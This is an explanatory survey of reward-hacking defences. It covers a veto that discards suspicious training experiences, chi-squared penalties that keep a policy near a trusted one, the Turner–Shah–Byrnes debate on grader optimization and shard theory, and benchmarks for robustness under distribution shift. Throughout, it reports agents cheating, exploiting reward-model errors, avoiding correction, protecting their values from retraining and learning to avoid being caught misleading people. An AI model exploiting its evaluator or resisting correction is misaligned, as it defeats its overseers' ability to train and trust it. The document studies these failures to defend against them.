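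In this task, the filtered agent needed very little training in the safe version to avoid cheating. Without it, the agent cheated just like the ordinary one. After 100 training steps it avoided cheating with some seeds, and after 300 with all of them, although with most seeds it hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

### Which parts of the method matter

The copies need enough updates for their behaviour to change before they are compared. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, the filter didn't reliably prevent cheating, because one update rarely changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changes, its value function and reward model both give the cheating high scores, so the filter doesn't reject it. In Box Moving, each copy instead trained for 500 updates before the comparison. With too few updates, the agent learned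 to cheat more slowly but still learned it.

Giving suspicious experiences a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them. The penalties stayed in the buffer and discouraged the copies from cheating, so the comparison no longer showed what the next suspicious experience would lead to.

In the most informative test, the researchers removed the veto. They trained the reward model on the clean data, froze it, and then let the agent train on every experience, using the predicted reward in place of the observed one. This method matched training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. In those tasks, most of the protection seems to come from having learned a reward model before the agent could cheat.

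Without the veto, nine of ten seeds in Absent Supervisor did worse than the worst agent trained on the intended reward. In one Ant run, the agent found errors in the frozen reward model and drove the predicted return far above any return it could actually achieve. The reward models in best-of-N selection had the same weakness. Agents also did badly in Tomato Watering without the veto, but that comparison is unfair because the veto came with extra information about the environment.

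For Ant and HalfCheetah, each check takes 20,000 training updates and 200,000 simulated steps, so the method is practical only if most experiences skip the check. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for Reacher (135 minutes against 75), 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. But skipping checks lets through any hack that changes the reward by less than the threshold. Since the reward model learns from what passes, a reward that drifts slowly might never trigger a check.

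### Where the veto fails

The filter became less reliable in two variants of Absent Supervisor where the full environment differed more from the safe one. In the first, the researchers increased the number of supervisors from one to ten. The change was purely visual, but the reward model's predictions became much less accurate and the filter caught cheating less consistently. In the second, they removed two walls after the safe training, which opened a short route around the punishment cell. The agent could learn to use this route, but the filter again became less reliable. A larger reward error has this effect in the formula, and here the error grew because of changes that would hardly confuse a person.

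In Tomato Watering, the filter worked only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. The bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, so a simulator that predicted only what the agent sees would have shown every tomato as watered. A robot whose world model learns from its own cameras would have the same problem.

The main experiments on the other tasks also used the environment's true rules to simulate the copies. In Box Moving, a world model learned from 50 episodes of random exploration worked equally well. The researchers didn't try one in the other six tasks.

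The veto also doesn't block a mistake that the evaluator already scores highly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model has learned that boosts earn points, a copy of the agent that collects more of them scores higher, and the filter accepts the experience. A bad starting evaluator may become entrenched, as in the theoretical example of the agent that avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

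### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to prevent reward hacking is to penalize the agent for behaving differently from a policy that people already trust. KL penalties for language models do this, but they can fail when a reward model makes rare, very large errors. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a stricter penalty with a guarantee.

Their guarantee requires the proxy reward to have a correlation of $r$ with the intended reward on the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ in any way. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the trusted policy, and $G^*$ its gain in intended reward, each in standard deviations. If the new policy does nothing that the trusted policy never does, then

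$$G^* \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the trusted one. If the correlation is 0.6, the proxy gain is 0.9 and the divergence is 1, the intended reward improves by at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.17 standard deviations. If the divergence is 2 instead, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees any improvement.

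The $\chi^2$ divergence rises much more than KL when a policy favours behaviour that the trusted policy almost never shows. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy that favoured extremely rare answers had a KL divergence of 0.13, but its $\chi^2$ divergence would be about 10,000.

It also matters that the penalty compares the states the agent visits as well as the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps every action close to the trusted policy but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

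Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty with five random seeds per task. The table shows the median intended reward, in thousands for glucose and traffic.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
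| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The most striking result came from the gridworld, where the agent with the penalty did better than one trained on the intended reward. But the trusted policy in the gridworld had learned from the intended reward, and the researchers had then made 10 per cent of its actions random to leave room for improvement. The glucose control result is stronger evidence because the trusted policy there imitated an existing insulin controller. The penalty closed 86 per cent of the gap between that policy and an agent trained on the intended reward. In the pandemic task, it closed only 11 per cent.

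The method also works for language models. Over five runs, a model trained with a $\chi^2$ penalty beat the trusted model in 52 to 54 per cent of comparisons. With a KL penalty, the range was 12 to 54 per cent, because one run ended in reward hacking.

These results use the penalty strength that gave the best intended reward on each task. In glucose control, a penalty five times as strong gave −113.3 and one a quarter as strong gave −93.3, both worse than the trusted policy. Developers without access to the intended reward could easily choose a poor penalty strength.

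Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original version of the method trained its divergence-estimating neural network too little, so the agent still visited some states that the trusted policy never reached. Longer training greatly reduced this. Their own method optimizes the policy for the worst intended reward that fits the assumed correlation, which gives a slightly tighter guarantee. In the example above, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.17 to 0.19.

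### Can one penalty strength do both jobs?

A penalty has to be strong enough to deter cheating and weak enough to allow real improvement. Suppose the trusted policy earns an observed return of 10, a good policy at a distance of 2 from it earns 20, and a cheating policy at a distance of 4 earns 60. The good policy beats the trusted one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below (20 − 10)/2 = 5. It beats the cheating policy only if the penalty is above (60 − 20)/(4 − 2) = 20, so no penalty meets both conditions. If the cheating policy were at a distance of 12, any penalty between 4 and 5 would work.

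Opryshko and colleagues made this calculation for their four gridworlds, using the frozen agent as the trusted policy. The table shows the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable penalty exists. The comparison requires policies with some randomness, which the researchers added in two ways. In one version, the agent chose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. In the other, it took a random action 5 per cent of the time.

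| Randomness | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By estimated value | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| By estimated value | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random actions | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random actions | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty worked, although the filter with the veto did well. But the calculation ranks only three fixed policies, and training with a penalty could find a fourth that improves on the trusted policy without cheating, as it did in glucose control. The table shows that a penalty often can't select the best policy, but a developer may be satisfied with a safe improvement.

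How well a penalty works also depends heavily on the trusted policy. A penalty worked very well in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato gridworld, where the trusted policy was already good. In Tomato Watering, where the trusted policy came from limited training in a safe version, there was usually no suitable penalty strength. Developers with a competent policy and no simulator have good reason to prefer the penalty. The veto is more promising when the best behaviour is far from that of any policy they already trust, provided they have clean starting data and a simulator that the hack can't exploit.

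## Do an agent's own values have to be robust?

Opryshko and colleagues' veto uses an agent's present values to judge what it should learn. An agent that plans also uses those values to choose between courses of action, so it contains its own filter. In best-of-N selection, the highest-scoring option was sometimes the one the evaluator had overrated most. If an agent's values work in the same way, a very capable planner would need values that let it sensibly judge every plan it could think of. Since 2022, alignment researchers have debated whether this is true, mostly through thought experiments.

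### Aiming at high ratings

In a series of essays in 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against training agents to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, a design he calls grader optimization. For example, engineers who want an AI to make a huge number of diamonds might build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, then train an agent to find the plans that the evaluator rates most highly. Even if the training works perfectly, the agent cares about ratings rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the evaluator suits it just as well as one that makes diamonds.

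To illustrate the difference, Turner imagines a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard ("value-child") or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard ("evaluation-child"). At first the two behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve the teacher slightly higher. As evaluation-child gets to know her better, he spends more time near the gym teacher and less on his work. Much later, he discers that drawing certain marks on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees would make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, since it involves no hard work.

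An agent is a grader optimizer only if it aims for the high rating itself. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't one, because he wants the fun and uses the rating only to choose. He would be one if his only aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. The argument also isn't about rewards that engineers give during training, which change an agent without necessarily becoming its aim. A language model trained on a reward model's scores may therefore fall outside the argument, although training can still exploit the reward model's errors.

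The danger depends on how widely the agent searches. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are $10^{100}$ plans. Suppose the evaluator wildly overrates only one plan in $10^{50}$. If the agent considers a thousand plans drawn at random, the chance that they include one of these is about $10^{-47}$. But there are $10^{50}$ such plans in total, so an agent that compared every plan would choose one. An agent that studies how the evaluator works could find one without comparing every plan.

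Turner considered several repairs and rejected them. The evaluator could distrust very high ratings, but it would then rely on an estimate of its own errors, and the search would find the flaws in that estimate. The agent could choose at random among plans above a threshold, but harmful plans may pass the threshold too. Engineers could make the evaluator smarter as the agent gets smarter, but this assumes that judging a plan is easier than devising one, which may not be true when the agent designs its plans to mislead the evaluator. Turner's personal judgement was that there is about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about a 90 per cent chance even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

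The problem seems equally hard whether the goal is to plant flowers, pet dogs or make diamonds, which suggested to Turner that it comes from the design rather than the goals. An evaluator that approves only one exact plan, such as sitting on a certain chair and chewing gum in a certain way, leaves nothing to exploit. But it is useful only to people who already know which plan they want.

Judging the future by present values, as current utility optimization requires, doesn't avoid the problem either. Evaluation-child already judges every plan by his present model of his mother, and he can exploit that model without changing it.

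### Values as influences on the search

Turner's alternative comes from shard theory, a proposal about how reward shapes what an agent values. The overview *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers an inborn reward, which strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, including one that makes him reach for bright red discs. That computation is more likely to run the next time a red disc appears. If crying helped to bring the lollipop closer, the reward strengthens crying too. Over many rewards, such computations join into larger ones called shards, each of which influences behaviour in particular situations.

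This way of assigning credit is crude, so the theory predicts that an agent will learn many stand-ins for reward. This prediction would fit the maze agents that still valued an object from an earlier stage of training, though other theories could explain their behavior too.

On this view, a value is an influence on decisions and not a score to maximize. We can model it by letting each shard $i$ add an amount $s_i(a,c)$ in favour of action $a$ in context $c$:

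$$P(a \mid c) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i s_i(a,c)\Big)$$

Suppose three habits of thought add 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to the log-odds of going out to buy candy, and nothing favours staying in. The odds of going are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. If the weakest habit disappears, the odds fall to about 12 to 1, and the person still nearly always goes. Now suppose an evaluator rates every plan correctly on a scale from 0 to 10, except for one worthless plan that it rates at 11. An agent that searches all plans for the highest rating will choose the worthless one. The candy example illustrates Turner's claim that values can be imperfect, or non-robust, without causing disaster.

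A reflective agent, one that can predict its own thinking, can also decide what to think about. Turner describes value-child's first day at school with his new values, when his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He foresees that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in mathematics. He wants to learn, so he asks a friend about a homework problem and starts to walk away. Similarly, an AI that values diamonds might predict that if it simulated a hostile superintelligence, the superintelligence would trick it. Being tricked leads to fewer diamonds, so the AI works on its manufacturing methods instead.

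An agent can use the same foresight to protect its values from training. *Shard Theory* gives the example of a student who turns down the best law school that admitted them because they fear its culture would reward their selfish tendencies.

This protection works only if the agent can foresee the danger. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. He can stay away if he knows this about himself, but if a new house has the same effect, he will find out only once he is inside. An agent has the same difficulty with a situation unlike any in its training.

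Turner's own sketch of a planning program still scores plans, as the old design did. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time and accepts one that should lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. It considers far fewer plans than an exhaustive search would, but thousands of small improvements can add up to strong selection for whatever scores well.

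*Shard Theory* acknowledges that it has no good explanation of how people get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes. It also says that the research programme will probably fail, as most new theories do, but that experiments on trained agents can test many of its predictions.

### Thought generators and thought assessors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, gives a more detailed account of how an agent could judge its own ideas. It describes the human brain and also "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn in a similar way. In outline, it works as follows:

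1. A thought generator produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym". Plans are one kind of thought.
2. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, the thought assessors, each predict something about it, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or how good it is overall.
3. An inborn steering system either accepts the overall judgement or overrides it with information of its own, such as pain or hunger.
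4. If the result is good, the thought persists and can control what the person does. If it is bad, the thought fades and the generator produces another, perhaps "I'll go to the café".
5. The assessors learn by comparing their predictions with the signals that the steering system sends afterwards.

When this filter rejects a thought, the agent thinks of something else. The agent also updates its beliefs and its desires separately. Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has a better picture of the world but the same desires, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it has a new desire. An agent may therefore understand a changed environment well before its desires adjust to it.

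The assessor of overall value has to judge ideas that nobody has ever rewarded. In Byrnes's account it does so by adding up the values of the familiar parts, roughly as follows:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i v_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ measures how strongly part $i$ is present in the thought, and $v_i$ is the value that past rewards have given that part. If eating candy is worth 3 and standing up while tired is worth −2, the thought of getting up for candy is worth 1, and the person gets up. Even an odd combination, such as a stethoscope with a built-in laser, immediately gets a value, although it may not be the value the agent's designers would want.

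Suppose a cleaning robot has learned that bleach and vinegar are each worth 1, because each cleans well. The idea of mixing them is then worth 2, but the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas. If the robot predicts the gas and has learned to value poisonous gas at −10, the total is −8 and it drops the idea. If it doesn't predict the gas, or hasn't learned to mind it, the idea passes the filter. After a shift, the filter therefore works only if the world model predicts the new consequence and earlier rewards have given that consequence roughly the right value.

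An agent's assessors can also include a learned idea of what someone else would approve of. Turner thinks that agents aiming at human approval are unsafe if they can choose from a rich range of actions. Byrnes is more hopeful in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), which takes human pride as its example. A man who admires a friend for valuing honesty could successfully win the friend's praise by pretending to be honest. But while making the plan, he imagines the friend being appalled by it, which makes the plan unattractive to him before he has deceived the real friend.

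Byrnes points out two weaknesses. The first is that the imagined judge may differ from the real one, and it knows only what the real one knows. An AI inventing new technology will have ideas that its imagined supervisor can't understand or evaluate. The second is that honesty may depend on a remaining fear of being found out. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes admits that the temptation to say something dishonest brings to mind an image of getting caught. An agent far more capable than the people around it might find getting caught too implausible to matter. He also considers the possibility that honesty could survive without this fear, because some people take pride in a virtue even when they are sure nobody will know.

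### Should an agent's values keep changing?

An agent's designers have to decide how long reward should keep changing its desires. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that continuing the updates and stopping them are both dangerous. If the updates continue, the desires come to fit the reward signal more closely, including its mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback could learn that threatening people produces it. If the updates stop, the desires remain tied to concepts the agent formed earlier, which may not fit a changed world. Byrnes equates this second failure with goal misgeneralization.

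Stopping training at the right moment keeps a statistical model from fitting noise, but Byrnes doubts it would solve the problem here, because the intended value may not be the simpler one. Since people react when they catch an AI misleading them, it could learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", and stopping early would then preserve the wrong value.

Frozen values may also give poor guidance in new situations. Suppose engineers find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI, make the AI strongly desire it and block later changes. The concept is a bundle of associations, and a new technology may fit some of them well and others badly. A person who meets such a case keeps consulting their own feelings until they reach a view. These fresh judgements make the concept seem to extend naturally to new cases. An AI without human-like feelings lacks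 this source of judgement and might settle the case almost at random.

Language models can already give sensible answers about strange science-fiction scenarios, which seems to count against this worry. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction, so those scenarios aren't truly unlike the training data. His reply is fair for the scenarios people usually try, but it makes the worry hard to test, because anything a person can easily describe may have appeared in the data in some form.

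Updating only in certain situations might be a compromise. Byrnes suggests that human compassion learns mainly when other people are physically present and stays fixed otherwise, so that people don't gradually unlearn it by getting away with harming those they can't see. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* qualifies this, explaining that pausing updates doesn't by itself make an agent kind and tends to produce things like phobias and risk aversion. In the compassion example, it matters more that the reward responds to a belief about how someone else feels.

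In the same work, Byrnes finds both choices unattractive but leans towards continued updating, as happens in people. He would rely on the AI to use its foresight to protect the values that matter to it. Such an AI is the reflective agent that shard theory describes. It would protect bad values as readily as good ones, like the gridworld agent that avoided correction and kept collecting rocks.

### When the values are slightly wrong

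Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner had moved the problem without solving it. A capable agent selects very strongly for plans that meet some criterion. If that criterion differs a little from what people wanted, the results can be bad, whether the error is in an evaluator or in a value. The mother in Turner's story might produce a child who values difficult work for its own sake, so that he signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

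Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Removing one habit of thought from an AI that values diamonds would make it a little less effective in some situations, but wouldn't turn it against diamonds. Shah agreed that perfection is unnecessary, but said that an evaluator needn't be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit the evaluator's remaining errors. He worried that the AI might learn to value the wrong thing. If engineers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI, they may strengthen a desire for pictures. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, the AI may later fill the universe with quartz.

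The candy example can represent both kinds of error. Losing a habit worth 0.5 hardly changed what the person did. But suppose a mistaken reward has created a habit that adds 4 in favour of looking at pictures of candy. That outweighs the 3 in favour of real candy, so the person prefers the pictures about 73 per cent of the time. Turner is right that missing or weak influences are often harmless, but Shah is also right that misdirected ones aren't. The CoinRun agents show that training can produce misdirected values.

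Byrnes made a related objection to Turner's claim that an agent's values steer its search and the agent doesn't search for errors in them. Suppose an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's. If the AI finds an easy way to make what it regards as diamonds, it sees a clever solution, while the programmer sees an exploited loophole. The conflict remains, but the description of the agent leaves it out. Byrnes added that an evaluator can be non-robust too. One that averages over a billion remembered patterns would work about as well after losing a few. After they discussed this, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that his argument applies only where the evaluator's output is the main or only thing the agent pursues.

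### Where the right values come from

Value-child starts the story with the right values. Wei Dai, who also took part in the debate, asked how the mother gave them to him. Turner had no complete answer but pointed out that some people do care about working hard, so it must be possible. He suggested giving the child sweets and praise during work and explaining why. For the AI, he suggested taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds.

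This shows that such a mind can exist, but not that engineers can reliably produce one. People who value hard work developed that value through human instincts and upbringing, which an AI may not share. Rewarding an AI for collecting diamonds also does not determine which feature of the situation it learns to value. The same was true of rewarding an agent for reaching a coin beside a wall.

Shah therefore wanted to compare both designs from start to finish, arguing that if one side may assume that training instils the right values, the other should be able to assume an adequate evaluator. Turner answered that the two assumptions don't achieve the same thing. An agent that values diamonds will try to make them, but an agent that perfectly pursues an evaluator's ratings will try to fool the evaluator, even if the evaluator values diamonds. Pursuing ratings therefore adds a gap between the ratings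 and the diamonds to any gap that already exists between the diamonds and what people want.

Shah pointed out that two gaps aren't necessarily worse than one, because their sizes matter. A careful human evaluator might leave two small gaps where direct training leaves one large one. Shah also argued that the dispute affects practical research less than Turner believed. Even someone who wants to instil values directly needs ways to notice when training has instilled the wrong ones, and better human evaluation is an obvious candidate.

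### Who decides what counts as corruption

Shard theory relies on the agent to avoid whatever would corrupt its values, but the agent judges what would corrupt them by its own standards. Shah gives the example of an AI that runs many diamond factories and finds a process that uses slightly less energy but adds impurities. At its scale, a saving of even 0.001 per cent is worth having, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as a diamond. Each further search for savings will tend to find cases where its concept of a diamond is vague or mistaken.

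Turner replies that an agent that values diamonds wants to avoid such mistakes, while one that values ratings wants to find them. Wanting to avoid mistakes helps when the agent can check the facts, such as whether a stone is diamond or glass. It helps less when the agent has to decide how to extend a concept, because its answer may involve no factual mistake by its own standards and may still appall the people who built it.

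Wei Dai questioned whether even sincere agents avoid bad ideas well enough. Dai argued that people consider few plans and don't want to deceive themselves, yet they invent cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society would have to search through at least as many ideas as that society does. Turner replied that bad ideas usually spread because other people have shaped them to persuade, but conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

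Another critic expected the difference between the two kinds of agent to disappear as an agent matures. Suppose value-child had to study alone on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes cakes and never disciplines him. Nothing there would trigger his school habits, which depended on classrooms and friends. To keep working, he would have to recognize that he values hard work and adopt it as an explicit goal. But an agent can maximize an explicit goal, which brings back the problem that shard theory was supposed to avoid. Similarly, someone who starts out with separate wishes to be kind, cheer people up and never kill might merge them into a single theory and follow it to extremes.

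A defender of shard theory answered that adopting a goal is a decision shaped by the agent's existing values. Most people who take up an ambitious moral theory keep their ordinary decency. The critic replied that most people don't take their theories seriously, but that a superintelligence would.

The island example is relevant to any filter inside an agent because it involves a distribution shift. Values that depend on familiar cues are harmless in a new place but may also be useless there. In the critic's second example, someone who fears spiders accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. They don't think of spiders while planning, so the fear doesn't stop the plan. An explicit rule to check every plan for spiders would have stopped it, but explicit rules are also easier to take too far.

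### Reward as evidence of value

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026), a philosophy paper, proposes another way to separate an agent's aim from the signal that trains it. It starts from a puzzle about people. In reinforcement learning, reward both trains the agent and defines what the agent should maximize. If reward in people means simple inborn signals, such as the pleasure of sugar, then the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. If it means achieving goals such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how people acquire those goals.

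De Font-Reaulx answers that the signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and increase. The analogy is with sight. Light on the retina changes our estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. When we know that a picture is an optical illusion, we discount what we seem to see. An agent could likewise discount a reward if it knew that it had produced the signal artificially.

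The learning rule can stay much the same. In a simplified version of a standard rule, an agent that moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$ changes its estimate by the error

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

If a mouse whose estimates all start at zero hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1, the error is 1 and the sound gains value. Under the new interpretation, the reward $r$ is a reading from an imperfect instrument.

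A small calculation shows why such an agent wouldn't tamper with the sensor. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an activity is valuable. A valuable activity produces a reward signal 90 per cent of the time and a worthless one 10 per cent of the time. After an ordinary signal, the agent's estimate that the activity is valuable rises to 90 per cent. But if the agent has rigged the sensor to fire every time, the signal is equally likely in both cases and the estimate stays at 50 per cent. The agent would lose a source of information without gaining anything.

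This makes Turner's distinction more precise, because the agent pursues what the signal is about, not the signal itself. It doesn't show how to make the hidden quantity match what people want. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, so a man could organize his life around holiness even if nothing is holy. The estimates also go wrong when the signal is consistently misleading. If basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the agent won't learn the right values, however long it trains.

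A shift can create this situation. A signal that was accurate during training may become misleading afterwards, as when a sensor starts to fail. The agent can correct for the fault only if its model allows for the possibility. Opryshko and colleagues' veto has a similar purpose but doesn't need a model of the sensor, because it evaluates what a surprising reward would make the agent do.

### Which premises evidence can settle

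Some premises in this dispute follow from definitions, while others are predictions about trained agents that experiments could test.

| Premise | Kind | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting plans with high diamond ratings differs from wanting diamonds | Conceptual | The definitions of the two aims |
| An agent that compares every plan will choose the one its evaluator rates highest, even if the rating is wrong | Conceptual | The definition of the search |
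| Any evaluator that people can train will badly overrate some plans | Empirical | Determined attempts to fool evaluators, by agents at least as capable |
| Reflective agents foresee and avoid what would corrupt their values | Empirical | Offering agents experiences that would change their values, and checking whether they predict the change |
| Reward can instil a value close to the intended one | Empirical | Tests in which likely proxies and the intended reward disagree |
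| A slightly wrong value is good enough | Both | A decision about which outcomes are acceptable, then tests of how outcomes change with the error |
| An impure stone still counts as a diamond | Conceptual | A decision by the people who want the diamonds |

Turner and Shah largely agree on the first two premises. They disagree mainly about how large the errors in an instilled value would be and how much harm those errors would do. Thought experiments can't settle these questions.

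Whether real agents resemble either of Turner's two children is also an empirical question, and may depend on their design. The CoinRun agent, for instance, contained a critic but didn't use it to choose actions. An agent that chooses between simulated plans by their predicted scores does use its evaluator this way, so Turner's warning applies to it more directly, and becomes more serious the more plans the agent compares.

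## How to test whether a filter stays reliable

Engineers can't test a filter against every possible change, so each test supports a limited claim. A high score on familiar answers shows only that the filter works on those answers, and a test with a displaced camera shows only how well it works under that displacement. Wibowo and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who calls a method robust state which parts of the interaction changed in the tests and how.

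### Changing one component at a time

In a controlled shift, the experimenter changes one component, such as the camera or the physics, and keeps the others the same, so any loss in performance has a known cause. In one benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues discuss, an agent trained with PPO to run in the HalfCheetah simulator earned a return of 5,751 under normal conditions. Random noise in its observations cut the return to 901, while noise with the same standard deviation in its actions cut it only to 3,790. The same standard deviation may not make the two disturbances equally strong, but testing only with noisy actions would have missed this agent's greater weakness to noisy observations.

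The best method also depends on the type of change. On simulated robot-hand tasks, PIE-G succeeded 60 per cent of the time after a large change in colours and 16 per cent after a large change in camera view. For another method, SGQN, the rates were 32 and 51 per cent. An engineer who tested only colour changes would choose PIE-G, which would be the worse choice if the camera view changed a lot.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 17 algorithms designed to withstand change and ran evaluations under 273 configurations of disturbances. On average these algorithms did better than standard ones, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of change an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

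The timing of a change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, applies 22 kinds of change before the robot starts and 20 while it is working. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time when the camera changed before the start, but 60.8 per cent when it changed during the task. When the object that receives the item was moved, the policy did better if the move came before the start (56.7 per cent) than if it came during the task (29.2 per cent).

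These studies tested agents, not filters, but the same procedure suits a filter. Engineers can show it the same candidates before and after a change and count how many correct decisions become wrong. They should do this as well as compare scores, because decisions can change even when the ranking doesn't. If a darker room lowers every score by 2, the candidates keep their ranking, but a filter with a fixed threshold may reject all of them.

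### Performance after a change and performance lost

A system's score can fall less than another's because it was low to begin with. On a driving simulator, the method DrQ scored about 38 in training and 23 in severe weather, a loss of 40 per cent. Another method, SRM, went from about 92 to 45, a loss of 51 per cent. DrQ was more stable, but SRM still scored nearly twice as much in severe weather.

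Wibowo and colleagues therefore report the loss separately from the level. They put performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the last measurement before the change from the first one after it:

$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = Z_{\text{after}} - Z_{\text{before}}$$

A filter whose accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 has an impact of −0.2, and one that stays at 0.5 has an impact of zero, but the first is still more accurate after the change. A single measurement can be unusually good or bad, so for a frozen filter, which won't recover by learning, it is safer to compare average accuracy over a period before the change with the average over a period after it.

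Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* for models that predict where road users will go, using the terms quality and stability. Quality is a model's performance relative to a very simple predictor, and stability is its performance relative to the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split of the data.

They created the shifts from existing data by sorting about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes by a chosen property and keeping one end of the range for testing. In one benchmark, the property was the number of road users that have no bearing on the car's decisions. The test took the 15 per cent of scenes with the most of these road users and removed them, which ideally shouldn't affect the prediction. The simple predictor's error rose by 12 per cent, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. The error of a much better model, AutoBot, rose by 27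 per cent, from 2.6 to 3.3 metres. The simple predictor was more stable, but its error was still nearly four times as large.

Developers could split preference data in the same way, for example by training a reward model on shorter answers and testing it on the longest 15 per cent. Each split requires training a new model, so this would test the training method rather than the filter in use. The yellow-gem experiments showed that agents trained on the same data can differ a good deal when conditions change.

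### Separating features and changing the wording

A controlled shift can show that performance fell without showing which feature the filter relied on. To find that out, testers need candidates in which features that always occurred together in training come apart, as in the tests with pairs of objects in mazes. With two features, there are four combinations. The evaluator from the coin-and-wall example gives these scores:

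| | Wall present | Wall absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coin present | 10 | 1 |
| Coin absent | 9 | 0 |

Adding the coin raises the score by 1 and adding the wall raises it by 9, whether or not the other is present. Training covered only the cases with both or neither. Testers should check all four combinations of coin and wall, because an evaluator may use either feature when the other is missing, as the driving agent apparently did with the colours of road and grass.

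In such tests, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that policies with high scores on the original benchmark still made the same grasping movement after the experimenters had replaced or removed the object they were supposed to pick up. When the experimenters moved the object, the policies reached for its usual place. These results suggest that the policies had memorised movements, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes that they don't prove it.

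Tests can also reword a prompt or answer without changing its meaning; the score should then hardly change. With reworded instructions, the success rate of the policy OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1 per cent under normal conditions to 94.6 per cent, and that of another policy, π0, fell from 63.8 to 46.3 per cent.

A good result on this test can be misleading, because a system that ignores its instructions will pass any rewording test. In the same benchmark, some policies made almost the same movements when the instruction consisted of meaningless symbols.

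The test therefore needs to pair each rewording with an edit that changes the meaning. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and the correct answer is yes. "They are safe to take together" and "You can take both at once" should get similar scores, while "They are not safe to take together" should get a much lower one. A filter that passes everything makes the same decision after every rewording, but the edits that change the meaning expose the fault because it passes those too.

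### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent benchmark for reward models, with 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In most subsets, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and it is right only if the good answer gets the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the prompts came from people's unreleased conversations with chatbots, which makes it less likely that a model was trained on them.

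The table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original results, with an average of 84.1.

| Subset | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer an accurate answer to ones with factual errors | 84.6 |
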